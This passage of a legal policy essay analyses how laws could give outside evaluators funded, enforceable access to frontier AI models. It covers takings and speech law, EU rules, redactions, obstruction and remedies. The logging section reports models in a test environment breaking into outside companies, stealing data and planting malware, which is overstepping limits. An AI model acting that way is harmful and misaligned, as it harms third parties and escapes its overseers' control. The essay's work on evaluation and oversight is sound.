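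Charging evaluators could also create conflicts of interest. Non-profits have no sales revenue, so the fee would have to come from foundations, governments or wealthy donors, and some people who fund AI safety also own shares in AI companies. An established group could easily pay $12,000 for a query test, which is less than one researcher's monthly salary. A graduate student or a new organisation in a poorer country may not have the money, and problems they might have found in the model could go unnoticed.

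If the developer pays the evaluator's fees as well as hosting the test, any evaluator it wants to hire can afford to take part. The FRONTIER Act uses this arrangement, but it gives evaluators a reason to please the developer. It would help if the developer paid only the cost of access and the evaluators' salaries came from another source. The developer can't easily use the access payment as a reward if the law fixes the amount.

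An industry levy could supply that money. Each large developer would pay into a fund, which would pay evaluators without asking the developers whom to choose. The Massachusetts Senate's text allows for this kind of pooled funding but doesn't create it. Suppose an evaluation needs five people for eight weeks, including preparation and writing, at $1,000 a day each. That comes to $200,000, or about $440,000 with the $239,000 for white-box access. If five developers each spent $10 billion on AI, the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a very large developer, a 0.1% levy on that spending would raise $50 million a year. This would fund about 110 such evaluations, more than today's evaluators could staff.

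The base on which the fee is charged matters more than the rate. The Digital Services Act makes very large platforms pay for their own supervision, up to 0.05% of their worldwide annual net income, so a platform that makes a loss pays little or nothing. Under the same rule, OpenAI would have paid little or nothing in 2025, when it lost billions of dollars. Spending on AI development is a better base because it rises with the scale of what a developer builds, although companies would argue about which of their data centres count.

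In September 2025 the EU General Court annulled the Commission's decisions setting the European fee for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act. The court kept the fees in place for up to a year so the Commission could correct the mistake. Congress could avoid a similar dispute by writing the base, the maximum rate and the method into the statute.

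Since 2002, American listed companies have paid a levy, based mainly on their market value, to fund the board that inspects their auditors. The levy is a useful precedent for collecting money from an industry without letting individual companies decide how to spend it. But it funds only the inspectors, and each company still hires and pays its own auditor. A levy that paid the AI evaluators themselves would go further and give whoever ran the fund considerable power over them.

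A fund manager could deny a critic funding just as a developer can, especially if developers had seats on the fund's board. To guard against this, any accredited evaluator whose claim the accrediting body had approved could be entitled to a standard amount for that kind of test. Evaluators would then not risk losing a grant by offending the manager. Standard amounts would overpay for some tests and underpay for others, and organisations might seek accreditation mainly for the money. The fund could hold back part of each payment until the evaluator delivered a complete report, whether or not it had found a problem.

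## Checking the law against property rights and other legal limits

A developer that objected to a licence could ask a court to strike it down instead of arguing about the fee. In the United States, it would probably rely on the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The clause, which also binds the states, doesn't let owners refuse a taking if it serves a public purpose and they receive just compensation.

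A fee built into the law can therefore help it survive a court challenge. Musser compares a Massachusetts tobacco law with American pesticide law. The Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to disclose their formulas and gave them no way to claim compensation. A federal appeals court struck it down in Philip Morris v. Reilly (2002), but the two judges in the majority had different reasons. One thought that publishing a secret destroys the property completely. The other applied the usual test, from Penn Central (1978), which weighs the owner's economic loss, what the owner could reasonably expect when investing, and the character of the government's action. The pesticide law also threatened companies' secrets, but it survived, and Musser thinks this was in large part because it let companies seek payment through arbitration.

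### Trade secrets and fair warning

In the pesticide case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on safety studies and sued to stop the EPA from using the studies to approve rivals' products or releasing them to the public. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a trade secret is property under the Takings Clause if state law treats it as property. Patents may get less protection. Musser notes that a federal appeals court ruled in 2006 that patent owners have no constitutional claim when the government infringes their patents.

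Whether the EPA had taken Monsanto's property depended on what the law promised when the company submitted each study.

| Date of submission | What the law then promised | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about the agency's use or disclosure of safety data | No taking |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Secrecy and exclusive use for trade secrets that the company had marked | A taking, unless arbitration made up the loss in market value |
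| From 1 October 1978 | Ten years' exclusive use for some data, then use by rivals who offered to pay; public access to much safety data | No taking |

After 1978 Monsanto knew the rules and kept submitting studies because it wanted to sell pesticides, which the Court regarded as a voluntary exchange. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed about the earliest period, because the government had in practice kept such data secret and it was a crime for officials to disclose it.

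The same reasoning would support a licence for AI evaluators if it applied only to models that developers release or use after it takes effect. Developers replace frontier models so often that the licence would soon cover nearly all of them. If Congress promised that nobody outside the company would ever see a developer's test results, that promise could support a takings claim if Congress later let outsiders see them. It would be safer for Congress to promise only the confidentiality that the law will provide, such as confidentiality for training methods but not for evidence of serious danger.

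The argument from fair warning is weaker after Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that the government had taken raisins from farmers by making them set aside part of their crop. The government argued that the farmers had accepted this by choosing to sell raisins. The Court answered that selling raisins is not a special benefit for which the government can demand property in return, and it distinguished Monsanto as a case about hazardous products. A developer would argue that its chatbot is more like raisins than like the pesticides in Monsanto, and the government would argue the opposite. When a model can help people break into computer systems, I think the government has the better argument.

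### Union organisers on a strawberry farm

California used to let union organisers enter farms to talk to workers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. Cedar Point Nursery, a strawberry grower, challenged the rule, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled for the grower six to three (Los Angeles Times, *Supreme Court rules California farms can keep union organizers off private land*, 2021). The Court held that a right to enter private land is a taking in itself, so the farmers did not have to show that they had lost much money. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2021) points out that the rule failed even though it limited the organisers' purpose and hours.

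OnLabor's *Property Owners Win Big in Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* lists three limits on the decision. An isolated trespass is not a taking, and neither is entry that longstanding restrictions on property already allow. The government may also require access in return for a benefit such as a permit, if the requirement serves the same purpose as the permit system (an "essential nexus") and is roughly proportionate to the problem.

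This last exception matters most for AI. In his dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer listed inspection laws that the ruling might endanger, from food safety to preschool licensing, according to Lewis & Clark Law School's environmental law blog. The majority replied that government health and safety inspections would generally remain lawful as conditions of a permit, licence or registration. But a US company does not need a federal permit to sell or use a frontier model. Congress could create a registration system that made access a condition, though a judge who followed Horne might not consider registration much of a benefit.

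### Queries, visits and copies of the weights

These cases may not cover every kind of access that an evaluator might want. Queries to a public API are the easiest to defend, because the evaluator enters no building and uses a service that the developer already sells, and Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished the farms in Cedar Point from businesses open to the public. The Justice Department's *Reply Brief for the Appellant* in the Monsanto case had already called comparisons between data and the physical invasion of property "overdrawn".

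A developer could answer that queries run on physical machines. Horne extended the rule on physical takings to movable goods, so an order to reserve 64 AI chips for an evaluator for four weeks might count as taking the chips. This argument is weak for a test that uses a tiny share of a data centre but becomes more plausible as the test uses more computing capacity. It is also harder to treat an unreleased model as a business open to the public, because no customer can use it.

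On-site work comes closest to Cedar Point, because a team that spends a month in a developer's office is physically on its property. A licence may be more vulnerable here than the FRONTIER Act, because private outsiders would decide for themselves to enter, as the union organisers did, instead of being hired by the developer. The government's best reply is that Roberts found the organisers' access unrelated to "any risk posed to the public", whereas safety tests are meant to find such risks. That makes the evaluators look more like health inspectors. Having a public body approve each visit would help, because the developer could not then describe the evaluators as outsiders free to enter whenever they chose.

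If the licence gave evaluators a copy of the weights, a developer would quote the Monsanto opinion, under which an owner loses the property in a trade secret once it is disclosed to others "or others are allowed to use those data". The developer would add that a trade secret consists mainly of the right to exclude others. The government could answer that the Court was concerned with rivals who would gain from Monsanto's work. An evaluator bound to secrecy does not compete with the developer, and the developer can go on selling the model. O'Connor's opinion also supports some distinction between public release and confidential use, since she thought that using studies only inside the EPA might do less damage than publishing them.

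I find the government's answer persuasive as long as the copy stays secret. But if somebody steals it, the developer's loss may be enormous and permanent. A judge would reasonably ask why the evaluator needed a copy when it could have run the same tests on the developer's machines, and in most cases there would be no good answer.

### When the statutory fee is too low

A fee below market value would not normally make the licence void. In Monsanto, the Court held that a company that received too little in arbitration could sue the federal government for the rest under the Tucker Act, which allows constitutional claims for money against the United States. Because that remedy existed, the trial court should not have blocked the pesticide law. If an evaluator paid $5,000 for white-box work and a court later valued the access at $239,000, the Treasury would owe the developer the remaining $234,000.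 Congress could require developers to take the claim first to the fee tribunal and the public fund, as the pesticide law sends companies to arbitration first.

The Tucker Act does not cover takings by the states. Illinois or Massachusetts would have to provide its own way to claim compensation, or risk an injunction against its law. This is one reason to prefer a federal licence.

It is also unclear what market value means here, since there are no comparable sales. Courts generally measure just compensation by what the owner loses, not by what the taker gains. In Brown v. Legal Foundation of Washington (2003), the state used the interest on clients' money in lawyers' pooled accounts to pay for legal aid. The Supreme Court held that the state owed the clients nothing because they could not have earned any net interest on their own.

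On that approach, a developer could claim for computing power and staff time but not for the value of the safety findings to the public. A claim for sales lost after a bad report should also fail, because the evaluator's use of the developer's property did not cause the loss. If the weights leaked, however, the developer could argue that it had lost most of a very valuable secret through a disclosure that the government ordered. Congress cannot limit constitutional compensation by writing a low fee into the statute.

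### xAI's challenge to California

Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, is already using the Takings Clause to challenge an AI law, California's AB 2013. The law requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. It covers models released since 2022. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, and published a limited summary the next day.

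xAI argued that the law took its trade secrets, compelled it to speak and was too vague. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, thought the takings claim faced serious difficulties. A company can disclose that it filters its data without revealing a clever method of filtering, and he knew of nobody who had ever won a claim that a disclosure rule was automatically a taking of trade secrets. California could also describe disclosure as a condition of doing business there. He found that defence much weaker for models released before the law, since their developers can no longer choose to stay out.

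On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). He accepted that a dataset could in principle be a trade secret, but found xAI's takings argument too general. xAI had argued that differences between companies' datasets matter competitively, but had not alleged that its own were unique or unusually large. He was also unconvinced that the law was too vague, since xAI had used the supposedly unclear word "dataset" throughout its own complaint. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on free speech.

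xAI appealed. On 18 November it asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to reverse the ruling, and the court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The law remains in force.

This ruling gives the drafter of an evaluators' licence only modest reassurance. xAI lost on takings because it did not identify a specific secret, and a developer ordered to open its weights could easily identify one. But evaluators would see the material in confidence, whereas AB 2013 requires publication. LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks that reporting to regulators with limits on public release reduces the risk of takings claims. Confidential access for evaluators should also reduce that risk, though no court has yet decided a case about it.

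### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits laws that make companies say things. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards:

- Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws pass.
- Under the Central Hudson test for commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
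- Under the Zauderer test, the government can usually require purely factual and uncontroversial statements if they are reasonably related to its interest and not unduly burdensome.

Bernal applied the Central Hudson test to AB 2013. xAI wants strict scrutiny on appeal. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears that a broad ruling for xAI would endanger the disclosure rules in several states' AI laws, including Illinois's SB 315. In its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) brief, the Knight Institute asks the court for a more relaxed standard when a law gives the public accurate information about products.

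A duty to let someone test a model has less to do with speech than a duty to publish, because the developer provides access and the evaluator writes the report. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. If so, it would be harder for a developer to argue that giving access to the weights is compelled speech. Written answers and staff interviews are plainly speech, but a confidential answer about how a filter works is very different from a public statement of opinion.

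The developer's own risk reports could be more open to legal challenge than the tests. The Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that required online businesses to give their views on the risks their products pose to children. In November 2026 it allowed California to require companies to report emissions from their operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked required reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk (Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*). Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgements. A law that let evaluators judge catastrophic risk themselves would avoid making developers publish a judgement they disagreed with.

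### Inspections without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, including searches of businesses. In Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), hotel owners challenged a city rule that made them show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, or face jail. The Supreme Court struck the rule down by five votes to four because an owner had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before facing a penalty. The city could use a simple administrative order instead of a warrant, and officers could guard the register while the owner objected.

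This rule could also apply to private evaluators. In Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association (1989), the Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that private railway companies carried out under federal regulations. A statute that gave evaluators a legal right to search a developer's records could easily bring those searches under the Amendment too.

The government can inspect businesses in some industries without a warrant or prior review because those industries have a long history of close regulation. In Patel, the Court named only four (liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards) and refused to add hotels. A court would probably not add AI, which has hardly any history of regulation.

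A developer should be able to take its objection to the accrediting body or a judge within a few days, and should not pay a penalty until there is a ruling. Meanwhile, the law can require the developer to preserve the model, logs and settings, and ordinary queries to a public service could continue. This would delay the inspection slightly, but losing the whole inspection power in court would be much worse.

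### Property and business freedom in Europe

Article 17 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property, expressly including intellectual property. A government may deprive an owner of property only in the public interest and for fair compensation. It may also regulate how owners use their property, and does not always have to compensate them for doing so. Article 16 protects the freedom to run a business. Article 52 allows limits on both rights, but only if they have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact and are proportionate.

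European courts test proportionality by asking first whether the measure can achieve a legitimate aim, then whether a less burdensome one would work as well, and finally whether the burden is excessive compared with the benefit. Suppose the European Commission wants to know how often a model refuses dangerous requests. It could find out by querying the model, so an order to hand over the weights would fail at the second step. If the Commission needs to know what the model can do after retraining, queries are not enough, but letting the evaluator use an isolated copy on the developer's computers is less burdensome than sending the evaluator the weights.

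A case about football broadcasts gives some idea of how a court would treat a low fee. Sky Österreich had bought exclusive rights to show Europa League matches in Austria. EU law let other broadcasters use extracts of up to 90 seconds in their news programmes, and Sky could charge them only the extra cost of giving them access to the signal, which was zero. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the rule in 2013. It held that Sky could not claim a loss of property, because the rule already existed when Sky signed its contract, much as Monsanto had submitted its later studies under known rules. It also found the restriction on Sky's business proportionate, because the extracts were short and served the public's interest in news.

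A fee limited to the cost of access could therefore survive a legal challenge in Europe, even if a developer would have charged more in a free negotiation. The comparison is imperfect because access to a model could reveal a developer's secrets, while a 90-second football clip reveals none. Article 92 of the EU AI Act also provides no payment to the developer, which is easier to defend for a few days of queries than for a month of staff time.

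### Trade agreements

The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, TRIPS, has separate rules for patents and trade secrets. Article 31 allows compulsory patent licences, but the licensee must normally have tried to negotiate first, the use must be limited in scope and duration, the owner must receive adequate remuneration that reflects the licence's economic value, and an independent body must be able to review the decision. These conditions would apply to an evaluators' licence only to the extent that a test used patented technology.

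Article 39, which covers undisclosed information, requires governments to protect secrets against acquisition or use "contrary to honest commercial practices", such as breach of contract. I think the better reading is that an evaluator who follows a statute and keeps the secret does not violate this standard. A developer's home government could argue instead that governments may not license secrets at all, because Article 39 has no procedure for compulsory licences. Article 39 also gives special protection to test data that companies must submit to get new drugs and farm chemicals approved, but this protection does not extend to AI models.

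Several newer trade agreements restrict government demands for source code. Under Article 19.16 of the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement, a government may not require access to the source code of software owned by a person from another member country, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of selling or using the software. The rule could protect OpenAI in Canada, or the Canadian company Cohere in the United States, but it would not protect OpenAI against an American law. Weights are not obviously source code, though a developer might argue that they express an algorithm. Evaluators can query a model without access to its source code or algorithms.

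An exception in the agreement lets a regulatory body or court obtain source code for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action, with safeguards against disclosure. The EU's agreement with the United Kingdom also allows certain demands by regulators. These exceptions fit the Commission's power well, but they fit a private evaluator's general right of access poorly unless a regulator orders the access in the particular case and the evaluator works on its behalf.

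Making access a condition of selling a model helps defend against a takings claim in the United States, but the source-code rules forbid that condition when the developer is foreign. A regulator can avoid most of this conflict by ordering a specific inspection instead.

### The least and most risky forms of access

The table below ranks forms of access by their legal risk in the United States, where developers have the best chance of blocking a law altogether. The rankings are judgements, since no court has ruled on compelled access to a frontier model.

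| Form of access | Risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to a public service | Low | The developer already sells the service, and its loss is easy to price |
| Confidential documents and answers | Fairly low | The secret survives, but the developer needs a chance to object before any penalty |
| Queries to an unreleased model, or one with its filters off | Moderate | The developer has not opened the model to the public |
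| White-box work on the developer's premises | Moderate to high | Cedar Point applies to physical entry, unless a court accepts the comparison with safety inspections |
| A copy of the weights held by the evaluator | High | A leak could destroy the secret, and on-site work is usually enough |
| Compulsory publication of secrets | Very high | Publication destroys the property and may also be compelled speech |

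The order would probably be similar in Europe, but on-site work would be legally safer because EU law has no equivalent of the Cedar Point rule and courts would judge whether a visit was proportionate.

The two riskiest forms add little to most safety tests. An evaluator can usually retrain a model on the developer's machines, and can report that the model helps people make weapons without publishing how the developer trained it. White-box work on the premises, however, is both useful and legally risky. Congress could lower that risk by having the accrediting body approve each claim for a particular purpose, hear the developer's objection quickly and let the developer recover proven costs. Evaluators could still choose what to investigate, but would need an order before entering the building.

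## Writing the terms on publication, obstruction and remedies

A right to test a model does not automatically include a right to publish the results. The American song licence does not have this problem, because bands use it to release recordings. Evaluators, however, work under confidentiality rules, which a developer could use to keep a report private unless the statute prevents it.

Developers and evaluators were negotiating over this in autumn 2026. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies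 feared that embedded evaluators would take secrets to rivals. They were discussing whether to have employees watch the evaluators at work, and whether to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If that bar applied to whole organisations, METR could no longer work at both Anthropic and OpenAI at once.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted strict control over what evaluators publish until at least 5 October, though one of the sources thought Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. OpenAI replied that it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, while new firms need its approval until they have learned how its models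 work.

Anthropic's reply does not fit every engagement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, although METR had worked with the company before. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers made minor changes after its feedback but kept their conclusions. They had agreed to the veto and redaction terms before the more generous terms of 15 October.

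### What should stay secret

Some findings are dangerous to publish. If an evaluator finds a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a toxin, publishing the prompt would help people who want to make one. Computer security researchers usually give a company time to fix a flaw before they describe it publicly. An evaluator could do the same, and could immediately report that the safeguards had failed, without explaining how.

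Commercial secrets are harder to write terms for. Anthropic gives computing power and training as examples of information too sensitive to share. It cut most of the best evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and explains in the report that it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is partly a safety argument, because anyone who thinks companies are already developing AI too fast should not want METR to publish information that would help them go faster.

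Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and trade, is now testing the limits of that argument. On 27 November he asked Anthropic for the full report, and Anthropic refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026), under the same title, replied that day that reasons not to publish the report don't rule out showing it to a committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. Byrne's argument is stronger. A confidential copy would carry some risk of a leak, but Anthropic's stated reason concerns rival developers and so doesn't apply to the committee.

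A developer's veto is a bad way to protect even genuine secrets, because the developer also has an interest in hiding bad results. Secrets and bad results overlap, according to a person familiar with past dealings with the companies who spoke to Reuters. For example, the amount of computing a developer uses for training is both a commercial secret and evidence of how quickly its models are improving. Even an unused veto can suppress findings, because an evaluator may leave out a passage it expects the developer to block. If a developer blocks a whole report, the public may never learn that it existed.

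It matters more because readers cannot rely on the evaluator's verdict alone, in the way that investors mostly rely on the verdict of a company's auditor. Auditors apply settled accounting rules, but Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that developers do not make standardised claims which an outsider could check. Two competent evaluators could therefore disagree about the same evidence, and readers who saw only the verdicts could not tell which to believe.

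### Who decides on redactions

Under section 5(j) of the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the FRONTIER Act, the developer publishes the evaluator's report. It has 30 days to put a summary and a redacted copy on its website. Section 5(m) allows redactions only where they are reasonably necessary to protect one of these:

- trade secrets
- cybersecurity
- the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms"
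- public safety
- national security
- personal privacy

The public copy must describe and justify each redaction. This rule is useful, but some redactions are difficult to describe without revealing what they cover, as METR found with some of Anthropic's.

The third ground is too broad. The evaluator assesses risk-prevention mechanisms, so a developer could use this ground to remove a finding that a filter misses a third of dangerous requests. Congress could limit the ground to details that would help someone defeat a safeguard.

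The Commerce Department, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general can ask the department's Under Secretary for AI Security to review a redaction they think goes too far. The Under Secretary may read the full report in private and must decide within 30 days. The evaluator cannot ask for a review, although it knows best what is missing. It can refer a suspected violation to the attorneys general, but they may not take it up. The bill also exempts the reports from freedom of information requests, so a journalist could not get the missing passages from the department.

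Section 5(j) also leaves a gap, because it requires publication only of the regular assessment reports. Nothing in the bill expressly requires anyone to publish the supplemental report in which an evaluator withdraws an earlier finding of adequate safety. The earlier report could stay on the developer's website for months after the evaluator had withdrawn the finding.

The European Commission's regulation has a better procedure for settling disputes over secrecy. However, the procedure applies to information gathered for proceedings that may end in a fine, and the regulation does not require the Commission to publish its experts' results. Under Article 9, the Commission can set a deadline for a company to justify each claim of confidentiality, document by document. If the company misses the deadline, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. The Commission can also disclose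 a genuine secret if there is an overriding interest in doing so, a power the American bill does not include. The company then has a week to object, and if the Commission overrules the objection, it must give at least another week's notice before disclosure.

A licence could combine these rules. The developer would propose redactions within two weeks and justify each one. The accrediting body would decide which to allow, and either side could challenge its decision. Nobody could redact the evaluator's overall conclusion, the limits on its access or the fact that it had withdrawn an earlier finding. The statute should also say that the evaluator publishes its own report, because a developer that published it on its own website could choose when it appeared and how it was summarised.

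### Signs of obstruction

A developer can formally comply with an access law and still make a test useless. Outright refusal is the easiest failure to see, and at present it often breaks no rule. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. The failures below are less visible, and some can happen by accident.

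| Failure | What somebody would notice | Clause that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The deadline passes, or the developer keeps asking for clarification | A fixed number of working days to provide access |
| Low usage limits | Many rejected queries and tests far behind schedule | A minimum number of runs per day |
| A different version for evaluators | Evaluators and ordinary customers get different answers to the same questions | A duty to serve the recorded snapshot, and a right to check it |
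| Missing documentation | Documents refer to others that nobody has supplied | A list of everything withheld, with reasons |
| Loss of an account | The login stops working | No suspension without the accrediting body's consent, except briefly in an emergency |

The FRONTIER Act requires only "timely" access, and a developer could argue that three weeks is timely. In Europe the developer must meet the time limit in the Commission's decision and also act "without undue delay", so it cannot always wait for the last day. Under Article 13 the developer can ask for more time, but it must give reasons and ask before the limit expires. The Commission then considers whether an extension would harm the investigation. This rule is sensible because a developer may struggle to set up a secure room in a week.

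A usage limit that looks generous can still prevent an evaluator from finishing a test on time. Suppose an evaluator has four weeks to complete 5,000 runs, each using 220,000 tokens, for a total of 1.1 billion. At a limit of 100,000 tokens a minute, the runs would take about eight days. At 10,000 a minute, they would take 76 days, and the evaluator would finish only a little over a third of them in time. The evaluator would notice the problem on the first day, but if the rule guaranteed only "reasonable" access, it would have to argue about what limit was reasonable. The European Commission can instead set the limit beforehand.

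A substituted model is much harder to detect. If the model is public, the evaluator can open an ordinary customer account under another name and compare its responses with those from the official account. If the official account refuses 40 of 200 requests and the customer account refuses 24 of the same 200, the evaluator has good reason to ask why, because chance alone would produce a gap that large only about three times in a hundred. The cause might be innocent, such as a filter the developer was testing on some accounts.

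An unreleased model has no customer account, so the developer could record a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one number in the file. A technical expert could later recompute the code on the developer's machines to confirm that the file was the same. The expert would also have to check that the service was using this file, with the right system prompt and filters.

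The FRONTIER Act penalises a developer for misleading the department in its written response to an assessment, but does not expressly penalise it for misleading the evaluator during the assessment. An attorney general could argue that a false answer to the evaluator amounts to refusing access. It would be simpler to make misleading the evaluator a separate violation, as the EU AI Act does for misleading replies to the Commission's requests for information.

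The European ban on constraints that materially impede an evaluation is a useful general rule for whatever a drafter fails to foresee. It could cover all the failures in the table, and it puts the burden on the party that knows the system. But the parties can argue for weeks about what "materially" means, so a statute also needs the fixed numbers.

### Logs of the evaluator's work

The European Commission can have logging switched off to keep a developer from studying the test, but only "to the extent necessary" to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. That limit matters because companies also use logs to discover that something has gone wrong. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic checked its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. A contractor had accidentally connected a testing environment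 to the internet. Fortune (2026) reports that the models stole data in one case and planted malware in another, and that nobody noticed at the time. If Anthropic had switched off logging for those tests, it might never have found out about the break-ins.

An evaluator could make the same mistake as that contractor, or someone could steal its login. Turning off all logging would therefore be reckless when the model under test can act on a network, even if it were convenient for the evaluator. The limit on its power should stop the Commission from going that far.

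Detecting misuse and keeping the test confidential mostly involve different records. To detect misuse, the developer needs to know which account is active, how much it uses the model and what connections the model makes to other computers. To prepare a model for the test in advance, the developer would need the text of the questions and answers. The accrediting body therefore need not hold every log. The developer could keep the account and network records and encrypt the questions and answers, with the accrediting body holding the key. If an alert was triggered, the body could decrypt the questions and answers from the relevant hours.

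Under this arrangement, the developer's staff could not read a suspicious conversation as it happened, and an attack can do a lot of damage before an official retrieves the key. The developer should therefore be able to cut off a test at once if it sees unexpected network activity, provided it reports the interruption the same day and restores the lost testing time. The official who holds the key would also have to be on call at night.

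### Penalties, court orders and a monitor

| Remedy | Who can start it | Largest sanction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty under the FRONTIER Act | US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general | $1 million per violation for each day | Small for the largest companies |
| Fine under Article 101 of the EU AI Act | European Commission | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Can arrive long after the test |
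| Court order | The same attorneys general, under the FRONTIER Act | Penalties for contempt of court | A judge needs time and technical advice |
| Private right to sue | The evaluator, if the law allows it | Whatever the law provides | Too expensive for most evaluators |
| Standing technical monitor | The monitor, on a complaint or unprompted | None, unless the law lets the monitor give orders | Needs money and access of its own |

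The American penalty would be small relative to a large developer's revenue. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $137 million a day. If it obstructed a test for 160 days, it could owe $160 million, little more than one day's revenue, though it could owe more if a court counted several refused requests as separate violations. Microsoft put up with a heavier daily penalty, relative to its turnover, for more than a year.

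The European maximum for the same company would be $1.5 billion, which is a real deterrent, but imposing a fine is slow. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. It has five years from the violation to impose the fine. A request for access restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, which can be extended if the case goes to court. The threat of a fine may persuade a developer to cooperate from the start, but a fine imposed later cannot undo the failure of a test.

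A court order can address the problem directly, since a judge can tell the developer to raise the usage limit by Friday. The FRONTIER Act would let the attorneys general seek such an order, but the evaluator could only refer the matter to them. They may have other priorities, or may not want to fight a company the government relies on. A state could not easily fill this gap with its own law, because Section 9 of the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers about outside evaluation, including duties to provide models or weights.

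Congress could let evaluators bring their own lawsuits, as the CREATES Act lets generic drug makers do. That Act also makes a losing drug company pay the generic maker's legal fees, and a non-profit evaluator would need the same protection. Developers would worry about fighting ten evaluators in court at once. Limiting the suits to orders for access, without damages, would remove any reason to sue for profit.

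The monitor is the only remedy fast enough to save most tests. A small technical team at the accrediting body, with permanent access to each large developer's systems, could look into a complaint the day it arrived. It could check whether the developer had set the usage limit too low or supplied the wrong model version, which a judge could only learn from rival experts. Unlike Microsoft's monitoring trustee, which could only advise, the team would need the power to issue immediately binding orders, subject to appeal. It might grow too friendly with the developers it visited every week, so evaluators should keep the right to go to court.

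### How a dispute outlasts the model

Suppose a developer releases a model on 1 March and replaces it on 1 July. An evaluator asks for access on the day of release, and the developer provides it but sets the usage limit far too low. The table assumes that an attorney general takes two months to decide whether to sue and a court takes another two to rule, which would be quick. Both columns allow four weeks for testing and about a month for writing and redactions.

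| Stage | Attorney general and court | Monitor who can give orders |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable access | 31 March | 8 March |
| Complaint | 15 April | 10 March |
| Lawsuit | 15 June | None |
| Order to fix the problem | 15 August | 15 March |
| Tests begin | 1 September | 18 March |
| Tests end | 29 September | 15 April |
| Public report | End of October | Mid-May |
| Model replaced | Two months before the tests begin | About six weeks after the report |

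In the slower case, customers would have used the model for its entire life without the evaluator's findings. Testing a preserved snapshot could still reveal a weakness that the next model shares, but the developer could say, perhaps truthfully, that it had already fixed the problem. A fee dispute would do the same damage if the law let the developer withhold access until a tribunal ruled.

Reviews can be slow even when everybody cooperates. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November and covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, nearly four months earlier. A licence that sets short deadlines for the developer should therefore also set one for the evaluator's report, perhaps with a brief public warning first if the finding is urgent.

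### When somebody can sue the evaluator

An evaluator that calls a model adequately safe could face ruinous lawsuits if the model later helped cause a disaster. Section 5(q) of the FRONTIER Act protects accredited evaluators from claims over catastrophic risks in models they have assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and the victim must prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. An evaluator that followed the rules cannot be found to have committed such misconduct. Someone who lost only property could not sue, even if the evaluator had lied.

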